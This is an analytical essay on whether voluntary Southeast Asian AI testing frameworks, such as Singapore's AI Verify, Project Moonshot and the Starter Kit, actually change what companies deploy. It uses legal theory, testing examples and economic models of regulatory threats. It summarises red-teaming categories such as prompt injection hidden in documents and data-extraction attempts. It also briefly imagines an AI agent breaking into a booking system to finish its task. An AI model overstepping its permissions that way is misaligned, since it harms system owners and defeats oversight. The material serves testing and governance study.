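# Can Voluntary Regional Testing Frameworks Constrain the Deployment of Advanced AI?

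## What the frameworks are and what would count as a constraint

Voluntary regional testing frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI) are tests, or guidance on testing, that a group of countries promotes but that companies have no legal duty to use. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has issued such guidance since 2024. It recommends that companies use testing toolkits, which are software and checklists for examining an AI system, either by the company itself or by a tester it hires. Whether these frameworks change what companies release is an open question, and answering it requires a fairly strict definition of a constraint.

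Suppose a lender in Singapore wants to launch an assistant that reads loan applications and recommends a decision, first at home and then in Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam. The lender rents the underlying model from a company in California. Under the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024), the Californian company is the developer, the entity that designs, codes or produces an AI system, and the lender is the deployer, the entity that puts the system to use. A firm that builds its own system is both. The distinction matters for testing because the developer knows which tests it ran and where the model failed, while the deployer knows its customers, their languages and their paperwork. Kashyap (2026) points out in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that a model's results on English-language data are no guide to how it will read loan files in Bahasa Indonesia.

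The material available to the lender's compliance officer includes seven principles, a risk assessment template and an open-source test kit from Singapore, but most of the region imposes no duty to use any of it. Vietnam is the exception. Its AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. Malaysia's digital minister told Parliament in October 2026 that a bill would follow early in 2027. In Indonesia, two presidential regulations, on an AI roadmap and on AI ethics, were still unsigned in September 2026.

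Other laws still bind the lender. Feliren (2026), in *AI rules in South-east Asia*, advises technology chiefs to learn which rules are voluntary and which are mandatory, and counts existing data protection law and industry-specific rules among the mandatory ones. Han-Wei Liu, a law scholar at Singapore Management University, argues in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026) that a dedicated AI act is not a reliable measure of a country's capacity to govern AI, since Singapore may credibly manage the risks through existing general and sectoral laws. The narrower question is therefore what voluntary frameworks add to what other laws already require.

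### ASEAN and the Singaporean tools

ASEAN was founded in 1967 and has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Timor-Leste joined only in October 2025, as ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025) announced. Under ASEAN's *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), members decide by consultation and consensus and do not interfere in one another's internal affairs. The Secretary-General monitors how far members carry out their agreements and reports to the Summit, the meeting of heads of state or government. Serious breaches are also referred to the Summit, which includes the leader of the country at fault. These procedures apply to states, not to lenders or model developers. The list of ministerial bodies appended to the Charter (ASEAN, 2007), last updated in December 2025, includes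 a meeting of digital ministers and a council of telecommunications regulators, but no AI regulator.

Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, considers the 2024 guide's light-touch approach sensible because ASEAN has no central legislature and its members differ widely in their capacity to regulate. A more ambitious text, Fong argues, would not have worked. Fong concedes that the same flexibility could make the guide ineffective. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes ASEAN's limited enforcement powers and calls for a regional mechanism to review what members do with the principles.

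ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the grouping's first standalone, legally binding digital economy agreement. It covers AI along with payments, data flows and cybersecurity, and enters into force 180 days after signing, in May 2027. Countries that are ready for a particular initiative may go ahead while others join later. The mandate for the talks, ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), set a modest aim for AI, which was to establish mechanisms for cooperation between regulators. A duty of that sort falls on governments and does not require the lender to pass a test.

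The testing tools are mostly national. ASEAN's 2024 guide cites AI Verify, a toolkit that originated with Singapore's government, as its example of a tool that can test for several principles at once. "Regional" AI testing in Southeast Asia therefore mostly means Singaporean tools that ASEAN recommends to its other members. Singapore can require a good deal of a bank on its own territory, but it has no such authority in Indonesia or Vietnam.

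### Obligation, precision and delegation

Lawyers call texts like the ASEAN guide soft law, meaning guidelines, codes, standards and declarations that state how to behave but carry no legal penalty of their own. These texts vary widely, and political scientists classify them more finely. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits the legal character of a rule into three dimensions.

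- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses, so that others can judge their conduct under the procedures of law.
- Precision is the degree to which the rule defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- Delegation is the degree to which a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it.

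Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three because it binds residents, states a limit, and authorizes courts and agencies to apply it. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories expressly made it non-binding and delegated little authority.

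The ASEAN guide is at the bottom of the scale for obligation, since ASEAN calls adoption voluntary and adds that the guide does not replace any existing or upcoming law. Its precision is fairly low. ASEAN asks deployers to test their systems regularly for bias and correct what they find, but it sets no metric, pass mark or interval, so two lenders could follow the request in good faith and do quite different things. Delegation is close to nil. ASEAN proposed a working group of representatives from each member state to develop tools, support national policies and keep up with the technology, but did not list inspecting companies among its tasks.

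A toolkit raises the precision score but leaves the obligation score unchanged. When a company runs a specified test on a specified system, it produces a number in response to what was a vague request. Abbott and colleagues place technical standards in this class, with low obligation, high precision and low delegation. They observe that such arrangements can work for coordination, where each party has a reason to follow the standard so long as it expects the others to. Plug shapes are an example. Lenders have only a weak reason of this kind to run a fairness test, because a lender that skips it can still compete for the same borrowers as one that runs it.

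Vietnam's law scores high on obligation, and it extends to foreign providers of high-risk systems. Judging by Kashyap's account, its precision is uneven. The deadlines are exact. Companies have a year to bring systems that were running before the law began into line, or 18 months if the systems serve finance, education or healthcare. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must keep a contact point in the country and, if the system needs a certificate before use, a commercial presence or an authorised representative. The heavier duties for riskier systems, such as documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight, are less precise. The European Union has postponed comparable duties because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready, so a statute can be quite imprecise when it passes. The law is far from the guide on delegation because it has a regulator, which can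 turn to the Vietnamese bank or hospital that chose the model when a foreign developer is hard to reach.

These positions can change. In 1985 governments agreed a binding but loosely worded convention on the ozone layer, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, with precise rules on the substances that deplete it. An AI guide could harden in a similar way. Incorporation is the step by which a law, licence or contract makes a voluntary standard compulsory or gives it legal effect. Even without incorporation, a government may threaten to legislate, a label may influence buyers, other governments may apply pressure, or a supervisor may start asking about the standard when it inspects a firm.

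None of the three dimensions measures compliance. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left it out of their definition, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether more legal rules produce more compliance. Conversely, a text with no legal force might still change conduct.

### Adoption, process and deployment

If the lender announces that it follows the ASEAN guide and has run the Singaporean toolkit, it has adopted the frameworks. If it also sets up an ethics board, records where its test data came from and requires a loan officer to review each refusal before the assistant goes live, it has changed its internal process. If the test shows the assistant rejecting sound applications in Bahasa Indonesia, and the lender delays its Indonesian launch by four months or launches there for small loans only, it has changed its deployment.

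Governments and companies often report adoption as though it were a change in deployment. Counts of members, signatories or downloads measure adoption, and surveys of company policy mostly measure process. Only a change in deployment can count as a constraint, because a borrower in Surabaya is affected only by what the lender puts into service.

Even then, a change, delay, restriction or withdrawal of a deployment counts as a constraint only if it would not have happened without the framework. Judging this requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what the company would have done otherwise. The lender's own engineers might have found the fault a week later, or its banking licence might already have obliged it to check. In either case, the voluntary framework deserves credit for at most a week of the four-month delay.

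Under this definition, a test that a sound product passes is not a constraint, though it may have been worth running. A delay to a harmless product is a constraint, because the definition includes changes whether or not they do any good. Some constraints leave almost no trace, as when a company drops a product at the design stage because it expects a poor result. A count of visible delays and withdrawals will miss these, so finding no constraint on record does not establish that there was none.

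Process changes also matter more than the definition suggests. If a lender keeps records voluntarily this year, a supervisor can demand them next year. The records are not yet a constraint, but they may make a later one possible.

### The selection effect

The most common error in judging voluntary schemes is comparing firms that joined with firms that did not. Suppose 20 of 100 firms join a new testing scheme, and an evaluator counts the harmful incidents at each firm in the year before the scheme and the year after.

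| | Firms | Incidents per firm, year before | Incidents per firm, year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Did not join | 80 | 10 | 10 |

The scheme has had no effect, as there were 900 incidents in all before it began and 900 afterwards. Members have half as many incidents as non-members because the careful firms joined and went on being careful. Someone who looks only at the last column will wrongly conclude that the scheme halves incidents. This is the selection effect, the error of crediting a scheme with good conduct that its members already showed before they joined.

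It can also hide a real success. If the 20 firms that joined had been the worst, with 15 incidents a year each, and the scheme had cut that to 10, the same as non-members, a later comparison would show no difference between the two groups. The scheme would look useless even though it prevented 100 incidents a year.

The usual remedy is to subtract the change among non-joiners from the change among joiners, rather than compare their levels. In the table, this gives zero minus zero, which is the right answer. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. That assumption would fail if firms joined just when they were about to improve anyway, for instance because they had already hired a safety team. Better evidence comes from cases where something other than the firm's choice decided whether or when it took part.

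There are good reasons to expect selection in AI testing. Fong notes that compliance costs per employee are highest for the smallest firms, while larger firms can rely on in-house teams. Joining is therefore likely to be cheapest for firms that already have such teams. ASEAN's guide contains a small example of selection. An annex presents six organisations, including the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek and Singapore's Ministry of Education, to illustrate the guide's recommendations. Because these examples were published with the guide, the practices they describe must have begun earlier, so the guide cannot have caused them. The examples do show that the recommendations are feasible.

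### Evidence from finance, the environment and cybersecurity

Voluntary AI testing is new and has little track record, and few of those who use it have published data from before and after they adopted it. Finance, environmental policy and cybersecurity offer more evidence because they are older fields. Financial supervisors have long issued non-binding guidance and then asked about it during inspections. Singapore's monetary authority, for example, cannot fine a bank for departing from its good practices on AI, but it licenses and inspects that bank. Environmental schemes often concern something physical, such as a car's emissions or an area of burnt forest, which outsiders can measure regardless of what companies report. Cybersecurity is the most similar to AI because it also deals with software, products that change through updates, and attackers who adapt to the tests.

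AI differs from all three in ways that affect which of their lessons apply. A small number of developers build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and most of those developers are outside Southeast Asia. With so few firms, the kind of statistical comparison in the table is barely possible, and much of the evidence has to come from tracing individual decisions. Governments in the region also have less leverage over developers based elsewhere. They can threaten to revoke a local bank's licence, but they may be able to threaten a developer in California only with the loss of one market, perhaps a small one.

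AI products can change within months, sometimes without the deployer's knowledge. A test result describes only the version tested, so it can go out of date much sooner than a certificate for a car or a building. Kashyap therefore wants contracts to require advance notice of model updates and to give the deployer a right to suspend use. In the 18 months that Vietnam allows existing systems in finance, a developer could replace the model inside a lender's product more than once.

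Some of the most informative comparisons are with national or global cases, which have the best measurements. They can show how a threat, a label or an inspection changes what firms do. The size of an effect is harder to generalize to regional frameworks, because ASEAN's Secretariat cannot back a threat by drafting a law, as a national ministry usually can.

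## How an AI testing toolkit works and what it produces

Singapore's testing tools come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for telecommunications, media and the digital economy, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. IMDA set up the foundation in 2023, and it develops testing software with member companies. The older tool, AI Verify, tests models that classify or score things. Project Moonshot followed in 2024 and tests applications built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text. A companion guide, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), explains which tests to run on such applications and how to read the results. The Singaporean lender could use AI Verify on its long-running credit-scoring model and Moonshot on its new loan assistant.

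### AI Verify

AI Verify covers 11 principles that IMDA regards as common ground among governments: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being.

The lender first picks a report template, which determines the tests and checklists it will need. It then loads the scoring model file and data on past borrowers whose repayment records it knows. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, the software treats the model as a black box, so it feeds in data and examines the output without inspecting how the model works. The technical tests in the standard templates cover three of the 11 principles. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists these three as fairness, explainability and robustness.

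A fairness test compares the model's errors between groups. For example, if a lending model would have rejected 12% of the women who repaid their loans and 8% of the men who did, the gap is four percentage points. A robustness test measures how far accuracy falls when the tester alters the inputs. An explainability test estimates which inputs, such as income or postcode, affected the model's score most. These methods suit models that predict a category or a number from tables or images, and the toolkit's technical tests do not work on generative AI.

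Each of the 11 principles also has a checklist, and together the checklists contain 85 criteria. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* links each principle to the outcomes a company should achieve, the processes for achieving them and the supporting evidence. Under safety, for instance, a company should test regularly for possible harms. An employee records whether it does so and cites evidence, such as a test log or a written policy. A standard report relies on this paperwork alone for eight of the 11 principles. The paperwork should get less weight than the technical results, since a company can have a policy on human oversight that nobody follows. In 2025 IMDA extended the checklists to generative AI.

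The software runs on the company's own machines and produces a summary report, which the company can share or keep to itself. The company may do the assessment itself or bring in an outsider. Under the terms in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, only an unmodified report from the toolkit counts as an AI Verify report. The lender therefore cannot remove the page on fairness and still call the result an AI Verify report.

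AI Verify has no pass mark for the four-point gap. IMDA states that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. According to the sample report, companies "can" use bad results to identify gaps and take appropriate action "where applicable". The scheme does not require the lender to fix the model, test it again or tell a regulator.

### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

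Moonshot tests a running application. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows that the tester selects the application, enters an access key and chooses a test. The software then sends prompts and collects the replies. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with marking criteria. Others use red-teaming, which means attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave. In automated red-teaming, a second LLM writes an attack, reads the reply and adjusts its next attempt. The results go into a standard report.

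The score depends partly on who or what marks the answers. A simple rule can detect a card number in a reply, but deciding whether an answer about bank fees is true usually takes a person or another LLM acting as judge. LLM judges can mark thousands of answers quickly, but IMDA warns that they can be inconsistent between runs and may favour longer answers, so it advises testers to have people check a sample.

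The Starter Kit is a set of voluntary guidelines for testing before launch, and it covers five risks. It reached version 1.0 in January 2026, after a consultation in which more than 60 companies commented.

| Risk | What the tester does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Asks questions inside and outside the application's subject | Share of claims that are correct, and share of the expected claims that appear |
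| Bias in decisions | Compares outcomes across groups, or changes one attribute and asks again | Gap between groups, and how often the decision changes |
| Undesirable content | Requests toxic, illegal or prohibited material, openly or in disguise | Share of replies that are acceptable, and share of harmless requests refused |
| Data leakage | Tries to extract customer records, internal instructions or passwords | Share of attempts that succeed, and number of messages needed |
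| Adversarial prompts | Puts attacks in a message, or hides them in a document the application reads | Share of attacks that succeed |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for riskier uses. Testers start with the finished application, as a customer would use it. If the results are poor, they examine its parts, such as the filters on incoming and outgoing text or the documents it draws its answers from.

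This toolkit has little that is specific to the region. IMDA lists ready-made benchmarks for common situations. In January 2026, the one for harmful content in a Western setting was available in Moonshot, but those for harmful content and general facts in ASEAN were still in development, due for progressive release from 2026. A company launching in Vietnam or Indonesia could write its own tests but could not rely on a common ASEAN set.

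On 14 October 2026 IMDA added a second kit for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it opened, the decisions it made and whether it kept within its permissions. An agent may book the right appointment by breaking into the booking system, which a test of the outcome alone would miss. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the method's four steps: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and monitoring and retesting.

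### A worked example

Suppose a bank plans to launch a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees, cards and accounts. The figures below are invented, but the scoring follows the Starter Kit.

IMDA advises organisations to set their thresholds before they test, so that nobody changes them after seeing the results. The bank decides that at least 95% of the chatbot's factual claims must be correct and that it must resist at least 95% of attempts to extract sensitive data. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, likewise uses 95% safe responses as its default threshold. The bank also requires that the chatbot never give out another customer's personal details.

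The testers ask 200 questions and break the replies into 500 claims, of which 460 are correct. Full answers would have contained 575 claims.

- Precision = correct claims ÷ claims made = 460 ÷ 500 = 92%
- Completeness = correct claims ÷ claims expected = 460 ÷ 575 = 80%

They also make 150 attempts to extract sensitive data, and six succeed.

- Leakage rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts = 6 ÷ 150 = 4%

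The chatbot fails on precision. The bank is less worried about completeness, because a customer who gets half an answer can ask again. The chatbot passes the 95% mark on leakage, but two of the six leaks disclosed another customer's home address, which breaks the absolute rule. IMDA similarly warns that an application with 99% accuracy may still have critical failures in the remaining 1%.

The testers then look inside the application and find that an outdated fee table explains 25 of the 40 false claims, and that the output filter misses addresses split across two lines. The bank replaces the table and tightens the filter. In a second run, precision rises to 97% and none of the 150 attempts succeeds, although that result is compatible with a true leakage rate of up to about 2%. The tighter filter also increases the number of legitimate requests the chatbot refuses, from two to eight out of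 40.

The bank has used the toolkit to find out what was wrong, how often it happened and whether the repair worked. It must now decide whether to launch the chatbot, wait, or restrict it to general questions, and the Starter Kit does not require any of these. A rival bank with the same first precision score could have set its threshold at 90% and passed. Both banks would have followed the guidelines, because IMDA lets each organisation set its own threshold. IMDA does ask companies to base any later change to a threshold on evidence and to document it, but if a bank tests its own chatbot, it may be the only one that reads that document.

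Data protection law applies to the leaked addresses with or without the Starter Kit, so it would be hard to credit the kit with a month's delay to fix the filter. IMDA observes that organisations generally test when bad output could damage their reputation or cause legal trouble, and a bank already faces both risks.

### The Assurance Pilot and the Sandbox

The fullest record of these methods in use comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations with generative AI applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or being prepared for launch, and its tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed it. The applications included an airport chatbot, a hospital tool for summarising medical reports and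 an assistant that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients.

About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore. The rest came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other ASEAN country appears on that list, although one of the chatbots was for public-sector and utility clients in Malaysia.

Most of the lessons were about how hard it is to test well. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Standard benchmarks were little help in checking answers against a company's own documents, so most testers wrote questions for each application. Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. At Changi General Hospital, the testers checked the final summary and also compared the facts the LLM had extracted at an intermediate step with a doctor's version. This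 comparison could show whether a bad recommendation came from a misread report or a later stage.

Some tests found serious faults. A manufacturer had given its staff a chatbot that could search confidential product information, and the testing firm Vulcan tried to make the chatbot reveal specifications and internal instructions. IMDA reports that safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese. An English-only test would have missed this, which is a good argument for multilingual testing in Southeast Asia.

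Most of the tests were small, using a few hundred cases, though two firms ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence, and IMDA repeats the figure in the Starter Kit. The figure is too low. If each prompt independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of exposing the fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 63% for 10,000 prompts, and reaching 99.99% takes roughly 92,000. A test of 300 prompts would find such a fault about 3% of the time.

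The pilot is weak evidence on whether testing changes what companies release. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live when they were tested, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users. Only one had not yet been released. The AI Verify Foundation records no launch that a test delayed, narrowed or stopped, but the organisers did not seek access to the test results, so they could easily have missed one. Their stated aims were to develop testing norms, a market for testing services and better tools.

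A repair to a live product could also be a constraint, and the manufacturer's chatbot may be an example. Vulcan's tests led to recommendations to mask sensitive information and check who could open which documents, but IMDA doesn't report whether they were carried out. There is clearer evidence of a change in process at CREX, a start-up that produces carbon reports for hotels and tested its platform under a separate programme run by Meta. IMDA says that CREX now builds risk assessment and testing into each development cycle. It is unknown whether any hotel received a different product as a result.

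The Global AI Assurance Sandbox continued the pilot's work. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors across 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The total appears to include the pilot, since 17 pilot applications and the latest group of 13 make 30. Roy Choudhury's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) also dates the Sandbox from February 2025, the month the pilot began. The latest group was somewhat more regional and included an internal chatbot from Kasikorn Business Technology Group, which Vulcan tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

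Thirty applications in 15 months is few compared with the foundation's more than 200 member organisations, which include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. A company can join without testing a product, so Google's membership doesn't show that it has tested its Gemini models with Moonshot. IMDA's figure of more than 50 companies for the 2022 trial of AI Verify likewise counts companies that showed interest. Because the software is open source and runs on the user's own system, companies may also have run many private tests that aren't counted.

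### Accredited testers and a common method

Companies that want an outside test can struggle to find a competent tester. EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, reported a shortage of technical testers and no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. Participants in the pilot had asked for accreditation, meaning formal confirmation by a recognised body that a tester is competent and independent. The government announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, and the foundation launched it on 14 October. It accredited five firms in the first round, which Chee names as PwC Singapore, Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering. All five had tested applications in the pilot.

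According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors compare an applicant firm's technical methods with guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and examine its track record, finances and capacity to do the work. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing in which the firm has shown competence. A firm must also commit to business activity in Singapore, which may discourage small testing firms in Jakarta or Hanoi.

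Accreditation covers the testing firm, not any AI system. An accredited firm tests for an agreed list of risks at one point in time, and the company that buys the test remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk. The programme gives that company more reason to trust the result but does not require it to buy a test or act on one.

Hiring an outside tester makes an assessment modestly more independent, but the company still chooses the tester and will usually pay for the work. The criteria that the foundation published before the launch include no separate rule on conflicts of interest. The foundation has also accredited Resaro, one of its own premier members. IMDA describes these members as setting the foundation's strategic direction. This does not prove favouritism, but an accrediting body further from the industry would be easier to trust.

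Two competent testers may still give the same chatbot different scores because they use different prompts and different judges. Pilot participants wanted a common method that would lead two testers to the same result. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

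If the standard works, a hospital could compare scores from two suppliers of the same kind of chatbot, and a later law or contract could cite the method by its standard number. A common method is easier to agree on than a common pass mark. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark for applications, reasonably arguing that a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service.

### Limits of testing applications

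Much of what a test can find depends on choices the company makes before testing begins. In the pilot, each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers examined a selection of them. Most deployers were interested in accuracy, compliance with existing rules and harmful content. These are sensible priorities for a business, but they may leave out other risks that matter to its customers. For example, a bank could test its chatbot thoroughly for false statements about fees and never check whether it gives worse help to customers who write in Malay.

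The company also controls what the public learns. Three of the 17 deployers in the pilot are unnamed. Some testers worried about revealing their methods or the design of the applications, and the foundation took those concerns into account when it wrote the report. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a published list of successful attacks would help attackers. But it also lets a company keep a bad result private, so customers comparing two products may see only the favourable reports.

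Test results go out of date, so IMDA advises companies to repeat the tests after a significant change, such as a new underlying LLM, and to keep monitoring after launch. Kashyap wants contracts to include advance notice of model updates, which would make that advice easier to follow.

The largest gap concerns frontier models. The AI Verify Foundation designed the pilot to shift attention from the safety of underlying models to the reliability of whole applications. This was reasonable, because most existing work had focused on the models, and a model that performs well in a laboratory may fail once a hospital connects it to old records and local guidelines.

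Application tests can cover dangerous subjects. The Starter Kit's category of undesirable content includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and IMDA recommends a threshold of zero failures on the benchmark for the most serious illegal content. If the bank's chatbot refuses every such request, the bank learns that its safeguards worked against those prompts, but not how much the underlying model could help a skilled user who had removed the safeguards, or whether the model could break into a computer network by itself. Model developers and the government institutes that test frontier models are mainly responsible for answering those questions.

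Singapore has also organised tests of underlying models. In late 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought together experts from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, to test LLMs for cultural bias in the experts' own languages. IMDA reports that bias was common in everyday use and that gender bias was the most frequent kind. The exercise produced data for new benchmarks but covered stereotypes, not dangerous capabilities.

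When an application test exposes a fault in the model itself, the deployer may be unable to fix it, since IMDA notes that retraining or replacing a model is typically difficult and may be beyond the deployer's reach. The bank can add a filter, narrow the chatbot's task or look for another supplier, but the developer can keep selling the same model to other customers.

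## The threat of legislation and the European car emissions agreement

A bank can run Singapore's tests, get a poor result and launch its chatbot anyway. One reason it might hold back is a background threat, the prospect that a government will legislate if voluntary action falls short. Environmental economists have modelled such threats since the 1990s, and the European Union (EU) relied on one to cut the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars between 1998 and 2009. The car case is useful because official tests measured emissions before, during and after the voluntary agreement.

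### Why a firm would accept a costly target

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, set out the standard model. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary target. If the firm refuses, the legislature imposes a mandate with probability *p* and otherwise does nothing. The firm compares a certain cost with an uncertain one, and accepts if:

voluntary cost ≤ *p* × cost of the mandate

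Suppose the law would require 10 units of effort, and the cost of effort is its square, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. The mandate would then cost the firm 100. If *p* is 0.25, refusing has an expected cost of 25, so the firm will accept any voluntary target up to 5 units, half the mandated effort. In general, if *v* is the voluntary effort and *m* the mandated effort, the firm accepts when *v*² ≤ *pm*², so a regulator can obtain at most √*p* times the mandated effort.

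Voluntary action may also be cheaper per unit, because an agreement lets the firm choose its own method, whereas a law often prescribes one. If voluntary action costs half as much for the same effort, the ceiling rises to √(2*p*).

| Probability of legislation | Most effort obtainable, equal costs | Most effort obtainable, voluntary route at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% of the mandate | 141% |
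| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 4% | 20% | 28% |
| 1% | 10% | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no threat of legislation, the firm does only what it would have done anyway, however cheap the voluntary route is. How quickly the ceiling on voluntary effort falls as the threat weakens depends on how costs change with effort. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides on the model, uses a constant cost per unit. In that case, a 25% chance of legislation produces only a quarter of the mandated effort.

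The regulator also has a reason to accept half the effort a law would require. Holding out for a law with a 25% chance of passing would yield an average of 2.5 units of effort, whereas the agreement could bring 5 units for certain. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), an earlier version of the work, showed that a single firm and a regulator can always find a deal that suits both, and that a stronger threat generally leads to more abatement. The figures in the table are maximums, though, and a firm that bargains well will do less.

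The model assumes that both sides know *p* and the cost of the mandate, that the firm gains no customers by behaving well, and that it keeps to the agreement. Segerson and Miceli also treat *p* as fixed. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the regulator raise *p* by lobbying legislators. A firm can then weaken the threat by making a modest improvement early, which leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law. In their model, this early improvement leaves society worse off if a voluntary agreement follows.

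The assumption that firms keep their word is probably the weakest. Most voluntary agreements have no legal force, so when a firm breaks one, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, which delays any punishment. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that a firm may therefore sign only to postpone the law, with no intention of complying. Even a firm that takes the threat seriously will discount it. If the firm weighs a cost several years away at half of the same cost today, the ceiling under a 25% threat of legislation drops from 50% of the mandated effort to about 35%.

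### Free-riding when an industry signs together

Governments often make these agreements with a whole industry, which gives each firm a reason to leave the work to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms don't do so voluntarily. If both take part, each cuts two units, but if only one does, it must cut all four. The table shows their profits after any tax.

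| | Firm B takes part | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A takes part | A $96, B $96 | A $84, B $100 |
| Firm A does not | A $100, B $84 | A $64, B $64 |

Each firm would like the other to make the cut. But if firm B refuses, firm A still prefers $84 to $64, so it makes the whole cut alone. The industry reaches its target despite the free rider, but at a higher total cost than if both had cut equally.

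That result assumes the tax is certain to pass. If it had only a 25% chance of passing, two firms that did nothing could expect $91 each. Neither would then cut emissions alone for $84, even though both would be better off sharing the work for $96 each. In this example, a chance of just over 11% is enough to make the shared deal worthwhile for both firms, but one firm would act without the other only if the chance were more than 44%. A threat that would make a single company act can therefore have no effect on an industry, unless the industry can bind its own members.

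### The carmakers' promise of 1998

By 1994 the EU's environment ministers wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 g of CO2 per kilometre. CO2-based road taxes were the obvious means, but national governments rejected proposals for them in 1992 and 1995. In 1996 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, asked the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) for a voluntary offer instead.

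*Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from the archives of ACEA and the French carmaker PSA. In 1997 ACEA offered to cut its members' average emissions by 9.5% between 1995 and 2005. The Commission dismissed this as business as usual. In February 1998 it showed the manufacturers its ideas for a directive, an EU law that member states must put into effect. Its ideas included financial penalties for models with high fuel consumption and even trade bans. Carmakers also feared that the European Parliament, which had suggested a limit of 90 g, would make any draft stricter. Three weeks after the February meeting, ACEA offered 140 g by 2008, 25% below the 1995 average of about 186 g.

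The required pace of improvement had roughly doubled, from about 1% a year to just over 2%. The Kyoto climate conference in December 1997 had added to the pressure, but the archives contain strong evidence that the threat of a directive changed the industry's offer. Milor also found that the Commission's industry department had been willing from the outset to drop the ministers' 120 g target in the negotiations.

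The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, accepted the same 140 g target for 2009 after the Commission told them that the alternative was a directive. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a technical summary of the agreements, members of the three associations sold about 90% of the new cars in the EU. ACEA also accepted an interim range of 165 to 170 g for 2003 and agreed to consider 120 g for 2012.

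The targets applied to each association's members as a group. No manufacturer had a target of its own or faced a penalty for missing one. German makers of large cars had pressed for this arrangement because they did not want to stand out as the worst polluters. In 1995 Porsche's cars emitted 76% more CO2 per kilometre than PSA's. Milor found no evidence that ACEA's members secretly divided up the final target, a subject so contentious that it might have wrecked the deal. A manufacturer that made little progress could therefore hope that others would make up the difference.

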